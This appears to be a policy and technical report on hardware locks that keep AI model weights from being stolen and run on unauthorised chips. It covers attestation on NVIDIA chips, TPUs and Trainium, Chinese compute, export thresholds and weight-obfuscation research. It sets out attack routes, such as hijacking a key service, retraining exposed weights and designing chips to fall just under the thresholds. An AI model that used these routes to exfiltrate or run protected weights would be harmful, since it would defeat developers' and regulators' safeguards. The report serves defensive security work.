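Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. That puts the world total at about 20 million H100 equivalents and China's share at about 1 million, including the NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies had bought legally.

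Although 5 per cent is a serious handicap in a race to train the largest models, it is plenty for running a stolen one. A million H100s could run more than 60,000 copies of R1, at sixteen H100s per copy.

The figure counts only NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out Cambricon, Hygon and the processors that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves. TrendForce puts chips designed by internet companies at 20 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025. If market share is a fair guide to computing power, adding those chips alone would raise the total computing power China bought that year by about a quarter.

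Smuggled GPUs are the second omission. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, with significant uncertainty. Reports for 2025 describe shipments worth several billion dollars, or at least tens of thousands of chips. According to the Straits Times, NVIDIA's best chips were still entering China in September 2026, "albeit in modest quantities". The 100,000 chips from 2024 would add about 10 per cent to China's million H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, and about 3 per cent if they were all A100s. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American owners.

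Smuggled chips are a bigger threat to a lock than these percentages suggest. A smuggled H100 has the right security circuits, but its owner broke the law to get it and is unlikely to enrol it. Its last official record probably lists a buyer in another country. About 6,000 copies of R1 could run on 100,000 H100s.

The third omission is computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented chips already count towards the world total under their owners' names, and a foreign cloud company could enrol them in a lock. That would hinder a thief only if the scheme included an authorised-weights rule. Without one, a Chinese customer could upload the stolen plaintext weights to a rented server and run them there.

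### Could an Ascend enforce a lock?

Researchers have shown that a Chinese accelerator can do at least part of what running locked models requires. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a design for confidential computing on the Ascend 910A, an early chip in the Ascend line. The 910A has 32 cores for neural networks and four general-purpose cores with built-in encryption circuits, so it can do some security work itself. The researchers built the system and ran large language models on it. They report minimal overhead and no changes to the AI software that runs on top of it.

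This is a research prototype on an old chip. For a lock, Huawei or someone else would also have to give every chip its own key at manufacture, publish the certificates, and run a service that could revoke them. A lock against the owner of the data centre would also need a tamper-proof enclosure, as it would on NVIDIA's chips.

On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the CPU needs a protected mode too, because data passes from its protected memory to the GPU through encrypted staging areas called bounce buffers (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024). Xu described Huawei's Kunpeng 950, due in early 2026, as the company's first data-centre CPU with confidential computing. In the same speech, he listed many improvements in the Ascend 950, including new number formats and faster links, but did not mention a protected mode.

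Huawei has the CPU half of a commercial lock and a published sketch of the accelerator half. With a few years' work, it could probably offer something like NVIDIA's product. It is unclear whether a foreign developer would send its key to a chip whose certificate Huawei had signed, or whether Beijing would allow the arrangement.

### Why China would refuse an American lock

Chinese officials have already objected to much weaker controls than such a lock. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited claims that NVIDIA had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor or kill switch. In September, Beijing banned certain NVIDIA chips, a day before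 Huawei announced its new Ascend chips, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025).

The security worry and the wish to help Huawei are hard to separate, because both led to the same ban. But a chip with a hardware lock would openly include the features the regulator suspected NVIDIA of hiding. The chip would report its identity and the software it was running, and in some versions it would stop working if a foreign authority declined to renew a licence.

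The H200 shows how hard it is for the two governments to agree even on the terms of a sale. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* describes a January 2026 regulation that allowed exports to China under certain conditions. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the chips would have no military use and that model weights would not be transferred. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep NVIDIA hardware for their operations abroad. Months later, no H200s had arrived. Small shipments began afterwards, but ServerNews puts them at under 1 per cent of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue.

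China gave up a lot of computing power in this dispute. McGuire calculates that a million H200s would have increased the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 per cent, compared with relying on domestic chips. That implies domestic output of about 400,000 H100-equivalents, but with Epoch AI's later figure of 880,000 for Huawei, the increase would be about 114 per cent. On either figure, the H200s would have supplied more computing power than Huawei could make in the year, yet Beijing did not remove the obstacles to importing them.

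Xu gave the reason in September 2026, when he said China could not accept others deciding whether it got chips. He conceded that Chinese accelerators are slower than imported ones, but their supply is guaranteed. A foreign off-switch would take away that guarantee.

China also has little to gain from guarding American models. The day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale, and a lock against theft would rely on China to help enforce it. DeepSeek and many of its Chinese rivals publish their weights, so they have less need to keep them encrypted. Inspections would also be awkward for China. Aarne and Petrie want registries of chip factories and manufacturing equipment, which could expose how Huawei obtains restricted memory and processor dies.

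### What could make a joint lock attractive

A lock that China helped to design, and that bound American companies equally, would be a different offer. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If an agreement required participating chips to run only approved workloads, most of the restricted chips would be American-owned. China could also learn things about American data centres that its intelligence agencies would otherwise struggle to find out.

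China could also accept a lock in exchange for chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest using the hardware for sales to risky customers or countries, and a seller might offer better accelerators to buyers who accept a lock they can inspect. This bargain was probably worth more to China in 2024 than it is now, and it will be worth even less if Huawei's output grows as planned.

A third motive is fear of misuse by others. A stolen model could help terrorists or criminals in China as easily as anywhere else, and some Chinese companies keep their best models private and would like to protect them from foreign spies. China might support a lock against small groups for these reasons, but they are weaker reasons to accept one that also binds the Chinese state.

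### A lock built by two rivals

Both governments might want a lock without trusting each other's hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to get a design that both accept. Experts from both sides could examine an existing design, the sides could develop a new one together, or each could supply its own version of the critical parts. They suggest the last for countries that struggle to trust each other or to collaborate.

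In that design, each device would contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A hidden instruction in the American processor to release a model's key would therefore fail unless the Chinese processor also released it.

Some component still has to compare the two outputs, and whoever can tamper with it controls the device. Aarne and Petrie would protect that component with several nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Other countries could trust the result too, if they believed the blocs would not conspire against them.

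Nesting adds less security than the number of layers suggests. If China knows a secret way through the enclosure it built, only the American enclosure keeps it from the weights, and the same is true in reverse. Aarne and Petrie also say that physical defences are harder to verify than software or a processor's logical design, and may need a close joint effort after all. That would mean the rivals collaborating on the component that most needs trust.

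The matching rule prevents either bloc from secretly permitting something, but it also lets either bloc cause a refusal. A processor with a hidden flaw could start giving wrong outputs on a chosen date, which would lock down every device that contained it. China would then face the remote shutdown it suspected in NVIDIA's chips, although it could do the same to American devices. If both sides depended on the devices about equally, each might be deterred from trying. But American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so they would have more to lose.

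In a variant that avoids the duplication, the United States and China would each build the enclosures for chips used in the other country, so both would have every reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures if the builder has no access to the chips afterwards. They reject it for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips.

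Cost is a smaller obstacle. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplicating the security parts might raise their share of a chip's cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, which they do not consider fatal. Complexity may be a bigger problem, and they leave it to others to work out how the processors would work together. The scheme also suits two blocs best. Each additional bloc would require another processor and another enclosure in every device, and would give one more government the power to halt the scheme.

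## Would custom chips such as Google's TPUs be covered?

A lock agreed between governments would also have to work on chips that large cloud companies design for their own data centres, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium line. Both companies have already built some of the functions a lock needs, but they hold the keys and decide which software counts as genuine.

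### How much of the stock is custom

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That is about a fifth of the world total, and nearly as much as all the Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025. A scheme that enrolled every chip except TPUs would cover only about 80 per cent of the world total.

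Amazon's share is smaller but growing. In October 2025, it expected the AI developer Anthropic to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Each performs about two thirds as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal roughly 650,000 H100s by that measure. AWS says a server with 144 of the next chip, Trainium3, performs 362 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, so each chip equals about 1.3 H100s. The server has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for 13 copies of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

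Meta and Microsoft also design accelerators, but Epoch AI leaves these out of its count because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own with the chip company Broadcom. Start-ups such as Cerebras, which makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, also design them. Most of these designs can run many different models, so a lock would have to treat them like any other accelerator.

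Some custom chips have a single model fixed in their circuits. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, presented one in 2026 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Such a chip cannot load a stolen model, so it adds nothing to the residual compute available to a thief. But it needs no key to run the model it contains, so anyone who obtains the chip has a working copy. To have one made, a developer would have to give the model's weights to the chip's designers and factory, and a well-equipped laboratory might be able to read the weights back out of the silicon. The rules for a lock could reasonably leave these chips out of the count of computing power, but they would have to ban making them from a protected model.

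### What a TPU can prove, and to whom

Google's TPUs have come closest to the lock described in this report's first section. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. The TPU servers start up from a hardware root of trust, a security chip called Titan with keys installed at the factory. If the software matches Google's reference values, the server receives a secret key. Servers check each other the same way before exchanging data, and administrators cannot open a command line on them.

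Google extended this protection to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, which became generally available in late 2024. Earlier TPUs are therefore in much the same position as NVIDIA's A100. Google does not say that a software update could add the protection to them.

It is less clear whether a TPU encrypts its own memory. Google mentions memory encryption as a defence of the whole system, but describes it in detail only for the CPU servers. For the TPUs, it claims security "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the isolated environment that confidential computing relies on). The H100 does not encrypt its memory, so a lack of encryption would not disqualify TPUs from an early lock, but it would make them more vulnerable to someone who could open the machine.

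The larger problem for a common lock is that Google itself checks the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review by the security firm NCC Group that Google paid for, found that servers accept each other because a central Google system, Borg Prime, has checked them and signed a token for each. A rogue administrator would have great difficulty getting at users' data, but Google as a whole could still do it, for example by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. The reviewers considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware could always add a hidden way to get data out. They spent 100 person-days on the project, but their closest reviews covered software and communication protocols, not the TPU's circuits.

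Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but for now a rival developer or a foreign government cannot independently check what a TPU is running. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google used Intel CPUs and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs when Apple moved part of its private AI service to Google's cloud in 2026. Apple may have had other reasons to prefer GPUs, but customers can verify NVIDIA's chip without relying only on Google.

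### What Amazon's servers can prove

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds its security around a system called Nitro. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) says that a separate security chip serves as the root of trust and that no AWS employee can log in to the servers or read their memory.

Customers can now check part of this, because AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented servers, including those with AI chips. A customer prepares a complete software image and records its fingerprint. The server later reports the fingerprint of the software it is running, and AWS's key service can block the use of a key unless the two match. This check is similar to the key-release step of a hardware lock.

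It doesn't yet work on every Trainium server. The feature depends on a security module called NitroTPM, and in mid-2026 AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed servers with Trainium2, but not those with the first Trainium or Trainium3. AWS may just not have added Trainium3 yet, since it is the newest chip.

The attestation also covers the server's software, and AWS does not say that the Trainium chip signs its own statement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains why this matters. An accelerator with built-in support, such as the H100, can prove its identity and decrypt data inside its own package. If the accelerator is instead treated as an attachment to the protected environment on the CPU, data passes from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The paper calls this approach "not airtight".

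It is unclear from Amazon's public statements how far Trainium has moved beyond the weaker arrangement. In 2024 the company planned to extend its encrypted route from the CPU to accelerators, and AWSInsider (2024) reported that Trainium2 would support it. In later slides, Wilson says that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", but does not explain how. AWS promises encrypted memory on its host processors, but that is separate from encrypted memory on Trainium. A cautious count would leave Trainium outside the lock until Amazon fully documents the encrypted route.

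Even if the chips were perfect, the key service could still be attacked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, edits the policy that controls who may use the key, and decrypts the weights without attacking any chip. A developer can avoid this by running its own key server, but that server must correctly verify the evidence from every kind of chip it serves.

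### The maker is also the owner

Custom chips are in one respect easier to enrol than NVIDIA's, because Google and Amazon know where nearly all of theirs are. They keep most of them and rent out access, and there is hardly any second-hand market. Google has started to place TPUs in other companies' data centres, but a registry could still begin with a few firms' own records.

The same arrangement weakens the proof. When a cloud company runs a locked model on NVIDIA GPUs, NVIDIA vouches for chips that somebody else owns, whereas Google would be vouching for its own. That may be good enough for a lock against hackers, since Google wants to keep them out too, but not for a treaty that depends on detecting cheating by Google or by a government that can give Google orders.

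A common lock would therefore need outsiders to take part before the chips reach the data centre. Inspectors could watch the factory install the keys, or the maker could fit a separately built guarantee processor like the one in the flexHEG proposal. Google and Amazon would also have to publish certificates for individual chips and a way to revoke them, and add an authorised-weights rule.

Physical protection would take more work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from RAND, an American research organisation, for models that states might try to steal. RAND recommends that the protected environment should resist physical attack and that the key that encrypts the weights should never leave it. Neither Google nor Amazon claims that its accelerators would withstand an attack by the company that owns them.

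### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. Epoch AI says most of Anthropic's computing power comes from Google and Amazon, and SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon built up its Trainium2 fleet partly to train and run Anthropic's models. Using several suppliers helps Anthropic get enough chips and bargain over prices, but it means a lock has to work on all three types of chip.

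Suppose NVIDIA's GPUs and the newer TPUs could enforce the lock but Trainium could not. Anthropic could encrypt the copies of the weights for the GPUs and TPUs so that only approved chips received the key. For Trainium, it would have to keep an unlocked copy and rely on passwords and Amazon's safeguards.

A rough calculation with invented rates illustrates how much difference one unlocked fleet makes. Suppose the weights are on three fleets, and each year a thief has a 5 per cent chance of getting them from each unlocked fleet and a 0.5 per cent chance from each locked one, independently. With no locks, the chance of at least one theft is about 14 per cent a year. Locking two fleets reduces it to about 6 per cent, and locking all three reduces it to about 1.5 per cent. The 6 per cent figure is probably too low, because a thief who found two fleets locked could concentrate on the third.

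Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the plaintext weights once the encrypted version is ready, because a leftover copy may be easier to steal. A developer with a mixed fleet could destroy its spare plaintext copies, but it would have to keep the one its unlocked chips use.

The developer could instead reserve those chips for older or weaker models. But if the unlocked platform supplied a third of its capacity, the developer might have to turn away customers for its best model. A better temporary measure would be to keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected CPU environment in the same server as the accelerator. An attacker would then have to get into that server or tap the connection inside it, rather than just copy a file from storage.

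A mixed fleet can also make a model harder to approve, because each platform may need the weights in its own layout or number format. The authority would then have to sign several hashes and check that they all came from the same model. The developer will also have written a separate program to run the model on each kind of chip, so a thief who stole those programs along with the weights would have a wider choice of hardware, including rented TPUs and Trainium servers.

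### How a rule would define the chips it covers

A law needs a test for whether a chip design must include the lock. The United States already has one for exports. Category 3A090 of its export control list covers advanced processors, and an explanatory note names TPUs and application-specific chips alongside GPUs, so being custom does not exempt a chip.

The category relies mainly on a score called total processing performance:

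score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. If a chip supports several number formats, its score is the highest result among them. The score excludes any increase in advertised speed that comes from skipping zeros.

A chip falls into the stricter of two groups if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of advanced silicon. The density test prevents a company from avoiding the stricter group by dividing one powerful processor into several small ones. The second group covers some chips with lower scores or densities. A chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

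| Chip | Approximate score | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, seventh generation (Ironwood) | 36,900 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,100 | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090, gaming | 6,700 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| NVIDIA A100 | 5,000 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090D, gaming, for China | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
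| NVIDIA H20, for China | 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The scores are based on the makers' published speeds. On this test, the new TPUs and Trainiums are well inside the category. But export controls apply only when a chip or the technology behind it goes abroad, so the government couldn't use them to make Google lock TPUs that stay in the United States. Requiring locks on chips in American data centres would take a separate law, which could use the same definition.

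Renting is another gap, because a customer can use a TPU without receiving one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A lock would need a similar rule for anyone who rented out non-participating chips.

### Building just below the line

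NVIDIA has repeatedly designed chips to stay below these thresholds. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of the A100 limited to 400. A year later the government dropped that condition and added the density test.

The H20 was the next response. Its score of about 2,370 is just below 2,400, where the second group would have covered it. A chip with that score would also have been covered if its density were at least 3.2 points per square millimetre, but the H20's density is only 2.9 because its silicon is large, at about 814 square millimetres. The RTX 5090D follows the same approach in a gaming card, with a score 50 points below the 4,800 line and as much memory as the RTX 5090.

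The H20 is a capable chip for running a leaked model. It does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Eight H20s can hold DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits per weight. A lock that used the 2023 export thresholds to decide which chips to cover would not have covered the H20.

The US government eventually addressed this gap in April 2025, when it required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. A lock could include a memory-bandwidth threshold from the start. Designers would then aim below that threshold too, but they would have to give up bandwidth that people need to run large models.

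A designer could also keep each chip below 1,600 points, where the density test no longer applies. Ten chips with 1,500 points each would do nearly as much arithmetic as one H100. Paying for ten packages and the links between them makes this unattractive for a commercial data centre, but it would be more tempting for a state that wanted hardware outside the lock and did not mind the cost.

The authority could keep some discretion by covering any chip sold mainly for running large models, whatever its score, and by revising the numbers every year. But if the definition is vague, a start-up might not learn until its chip was finished that it had to include a security processor. That could favour Google and NVIDIA, which already have such processors and can afford lawyers.

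### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the nearest thing to a legal requirement for security features in AI chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that fewer end up in China. The bill would not require chips to lock model weights.

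The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. A House committee had approved a rewritten version in March by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, had approved adding the bill to the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

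As introduced in May 2025, the Act took its list of covered products from the export categories, including 3A090, so it treated consumer hardware as those categories do. Most gaming cards would be exempt because they score below 4,800 and their makers do not sell them for data centres. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card too, but it would be covered unless the final text adds a broader exemption. The earlier argument for leaving gaming cards out of a weights lock does not fully apply to a law about smuggling, since a smuggler can resell RTX 5090s to a data centre.

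The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the bill, would have given American companies the option of regularly certifying that all their chips were accounted for, provided that they kept the chips under continuous and secure control. Google could have met that condition for TPUs in its foreign data centres without changing the chip. Such certificates are reasonable for counting hardware, but a lock on weights could not accept them in place of attestation, because a company can know exactly where a chip is without knowing whether a customer is running a stolen model on it.

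NVIDIA's industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible, but at the end of November NVIDIA said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. If the Act passes, regulators will at least have a working definition of a covered chip and some experience checking such chips.

### A precedent from digital audio

The United States has required copy controls in one class of machine before. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital audio recorders include a system that let owners copy an original recording but not copy the copy. The Act left out computers because people did not buy them mainly to record music. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, a pocket music player that took its files from a computer, was not a digital audio recording device under the Act and so needed no copy controls.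 One reason was that a computer's hard drive did not count as a music recording.

The comparison holds for definitions based on a machine's purpose. A recorder was covered by the rule, but a computer that could copy the same song was not. Similarly, a data-centre accelerator might block a leaked model that a CPU server would run.

The comparison with music players fails in how people got the content. Record companies had sold millions of unencrypted CDs, so nobody had to break a lock to get a song. A developer can keep its weights secret, so a thief has to obtain them first. Home computers also copied music well, whereas a large model needs an expensive server and runs slowly on hardware not built for it. Because only a few companies design powerful accelerators, it would be easier for Congress to close a gap in the definition than it was with music players.

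## Can weights be made useless on other chips even after they leak?

Several research groups have tried to make leaked weights useless on other chips by altering the model so that the file alone doesn't give correct answers. A user would also need a secret held in a particular chip, a small part of the model that stays in protected hardware, or a layer that runs only at a monitored site. Some of these methods work on small models, but there is little evidence about how well they would protect a frontier model from a thief with a large budget.

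### Weights that need a key

According to *RBNN* (2021), Chakraborty and colleagues were the first to protect a neural network with a secret held in hardware. Their design, published in 2020, has three steps.

1. The developer chooses a key before training and stores it in a protected part of each authorised chip.
2. During training, the output of each protected neuron (one of the network's simple units) depends on the key as well as on its input. The weights therefore settle at values that are correct only in combination with that key.
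3. An authorised chip applies the key whenever it runs the model. Any other chip does the ordinary arithmetic and gets wrong answers.

The chip applies the key during the arithmetic itself, so the weights in its memory are never in a form that works without the key. Someone who copied them from a running machine would still need the key, whereas with encryption the copy would work. But the method requires special circuits, so it would not help with chips already in use. *Older and Wiser* (2024) describes Chakraborty's version as a change to the multiplication units of an accelerator resembling Google's TPU. The developer also has to know the key before training starts. Developers would not retrain a frontier model for each chip, so all the chips would need the same key, and a thief who extracted it from one could imitate the rest.

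Later designs get the secret from the chip's physical properties. *RBNN* uses tiny manufacturing differences in memory cells, which make the cells settle into a pattern specific to each chip when it powers on. *Older and Wiser* uses transistor ageing, with tests on networks such as ResNet and Swin Transformer, which people mostly use to recognise images.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) look for fingerprints in existing GPUs. A fingerprint can come from the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long sum, the rounding errors it makes, or the start-up pattern of its memory. The developer uses the fingerprint to encrypt or shuffle the weights, and an authorised chip measures its own fingerprint to restore them. With the wrong fingerprint, the accuracy of ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, fell from 95.4 to 10 per cent,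 no better than guessing among ten categories. Restoring the weights took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time at loading and did not slow the model afterwards.

The clock count has at most about a million possible values, few enough to try them all, and GPUs of the same design can share it. The start-up pattern has far more possible values and can identify a single chip. But with either fingerprint, the weights return to ordinary form once the chip loads them, so a copy taken from its memory would run anywhere. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware and say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

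The paper also tests "soft locks", which make a model inconvenient to run on other chips. Fine-tuning can make a model accurate only in one number format, or only with a certain share of its weights set to zero. A chip without fast circuits for that arrangement has to imitate it or give worse answers. In one test, a vision model's accuracy dropped from 93 per cent to almost nothing. Imitation avoids that loss, but it roughly doubled the running time of OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. That delay would probably not deter a group willing to wait over an hour for an answer. Number formats also separate participating chips from others poorly. The A100 has circuits for 4-bit integers and the H100 does not, so a lock based on that format would favour the older chip.

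Retraining removed some soft locks but not others. With half the weights set to zero, two ResNet models recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, but at lower settings they never fully recovered. BERT, an early language model, recovered about as quickly as an unlocked copy learned the same task.

### A small secret part beside an ordinary GPU

Running a whole language model inside protected hardware is often impractical. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhang et al., 2026) says that common protected environments have too little memory and computing power. *DistilLock* (Mohanty, Kang et al., 2025) puts the slowdown at about 50 times, because these environments often cannot use a GPU. An H100 can avoid this problem by running in protected mode, but an A100 cannot. Researchers therefore let an ordinary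 GPU do the heavy arithmetic on scrambled weights, while a small protected processor holds the secret needed to use them.

DistilLock does this by shuffling.

1. The developer picks a secret order and rearranges the model's weight matrices to match it.
2. The user receives the shuffled model, along with the secret order in encrypted form.
3. For each request, the protected processor puts the input into the secret order. The GPU helps with this step, but random noise hides the order from it.
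4. The GPU runs the rest of the model on its own.

The answers stay correct because the two rearrangements cancel. Let *x* be the row of numbers that represents a token, *W* a weight matrix and *π* the secret reordering, with *π*ᵀ as its reverse. The GPU multiplies *xπ* by *π*ᵀ*W*:

(*xπ*)(*π*ᵀ*W*) = *xW*.

Without the permutation *π*, the order of the input doesn't match the order of the weights, and the output is random. A row of *d* numbers has *d*! possible orders, far too many to try when *d* is in the thousands.

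Mohanty and colleagues built DistilLock to let customers train a small model using a company's larger one without seeing the larger model's weights. The larger models in their tests had 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights. The small model improved with authorisation, but its accuracy collapsed without it.

They then compared several designs on four models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights. In each case an attacker retrained the exposed weights on labelled examples from eight language tasks. The middle column below is for the 3-billion-weight version of Llama.

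| Design | Share of arithmetic in protected hardware | Attacker's accuracy, relative to starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 1.69 |
| ShadowNet: scrambles the main matrices | 12.3% | 1.58 |
| DarkneTZ: hides the end of the model | 3.6% | 1.41 |
| Serdab: hides the first layer | 3.6% | 1.09 |
| DistilLock: shuffles the whole model | 0.4% | 0.98 |

The stolen weights did not help the attacker against DistilLock. With ShadowNet and DarkneTZ, retraining them recovered much of the real weights' performance, even though ShadowNet ran far more computation in protected hardware.

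Retraining is only one kind of attack. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports an attack that breaks ArrowCloak, another scheme that scrambles weights, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in designs that prepare their random noise in advance. DistilLock also prepares part of its masking in advance, and its test results assume that nobody can break into the protected processor. One secret shuffling order unlocks the whole model, so a developer would want to use a different order for each customer's copy.

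Methods with stronger security claims can run more slowly. *Amulet* (2025) presents a scrambling method with a mathematical proof that the exposed weights reveal nothing about the originals. The model stays nearly as accurate, but running it takes up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU.

This approach is attractive for a hardware lock because the GPU needs no security functions. Mohanty and colleagues used the protected mode of an Intel CPU. An A100 beside such a CPU could run a locked model without holding the original weights, which should be much cheaper than sealing every A100 in an enclosure. An Ascend could work the same way after the usual porting, if the developer trusted the CPU next to it.

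### Keeping the most important components secret

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits the weight matrices themselves between a trusted machine and an ordinary one. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method that writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ranked by size. A few of the largest components can contain much of what the layer has learned. SLIP keeps those on the trusted machine, which may be a protected processor or a remote server, and puts the rest on the ordinary one. The two machines together compute the output of each split layer.

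1. The trusted machine adds random noise to the data and sends it out.
2. The ordinary machine multiplies the noisy data by its part of the matrix and returns the result.
3. The trusted machine subtracts the effect of the noise, which it has worked out in advance, and adds the result from its own part.

The final answer matches the original model's. The tests covered LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small, the largest of which has 7 billion weights. Removing fewer than ten components from a single layer could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from about 10 to several thousand.

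In a simulation with a third of the layers split, the trusted machine did only 1.5 per cent of the operations. Sending data back and forth added 71 milliseconds to the 150 milliseconds the ordinary machine took.

Those figures leave out the work of preparing the noise. To know the noise's effect, the trusted machine must multiply fresh noise by the exposed part of each split matrix, a calculation as large as the one it hands over. With a third of the layers split, it would do roughly a third of the model's multiplications ahead of time. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this step takes a lot of computation. It can run at quiet times, but it greatly reduces how much work unprotected chips take over.

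SLIP comes with a security proof, which *SLIP-SEC* (2025) develops further. The proof assumes that the exposed part of a model helps an attacker no more than querying the finished model would. This assumption has to be tested by experiment for each model. Refael and colleagues tried to restore Phi-2 by fine-tuning its exposed part. Versions that exposed 92 to 97.5 per cent of the model withstood this, though recovery became easier as more was exposed.

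### One layer at a monitored site

Scher and Thiergart suggest a scheme they call bottlenecked, distributed inference. A country runs most of a model wherever it likes, but a small, essential and secret part, such as a single layer, stays in a separate, internationally monitored data centre.

1. An outside data centre processes the user's text as far as the missing layer.
2. It sends the intermediate numbers to the monitored site, which computes that layer and returns the result.
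3. The outside data centre finishes the calculation, writes a token, and starts again for the next one.

Inspectors would then know about every use of the model while watching only a small fraction of the hardware. One of R1's 61 layers accounts for roughly 1.6 per cent of the arithmetic. If a service needed 100,000 GPUs, about 1,600 would have to be at the monitored site, and the others could be in secret locations.

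The amount of data is manageable. R1 passes 7,168 numbers from layer to layer for each token, which is about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. A prompt of 32,000 tokens would require sending about 460 megabytes in each direction, which takes just under four seconds on a one-gigabit connection. Delay is a bigger problem for a single user. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a model that normally generates 20 tokens a second will generate 10. Both sites can process other users' requests during the delay, so total output need not fall.

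Splitting a model between sites already works. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that networks such as Petals divide a single request among computers in different places, which makes monitoring harder because no one site does the whole job. Under Scher and Thiergart's arrangement, the model could not run without one particular site. They rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years to develop, though elsewhere they call it speculative. They do not report testing it themselves.

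The monitored site would have to be secure against its host government as well as hackers. It would also receive mostly intermediate numbers, from which inspectors could not easily tell what the user had asked. Scher and Thiergart suggest that outside sites also submit the full text, and that the monitored site re-run a small sample of requests from start to finish to check that everything matches. In the example above, checking 1 per cent of requests would require about 1,000 more GPUs.

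The hardest requirement for withholding a layer is that nobody can reconstruct it or train a substitute. How difficult that is depends on which layer is withheld. When Refael and colleagues skipped groups of layers in their three models, removing early ones did the most damage. In the DistilLock comparison, hiding the first layer protected the model far better than hiding the end. An early layer therefore seems the better one to withhold, though both results come from small models.

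### The cost of rebuilding the missing part

A secret part protects a model only if replacing it takes a large share of the computation needed to train a new model. Refael and colleagues suggest counting an attack as efficient if it uses significantly less computation than training from scratch.

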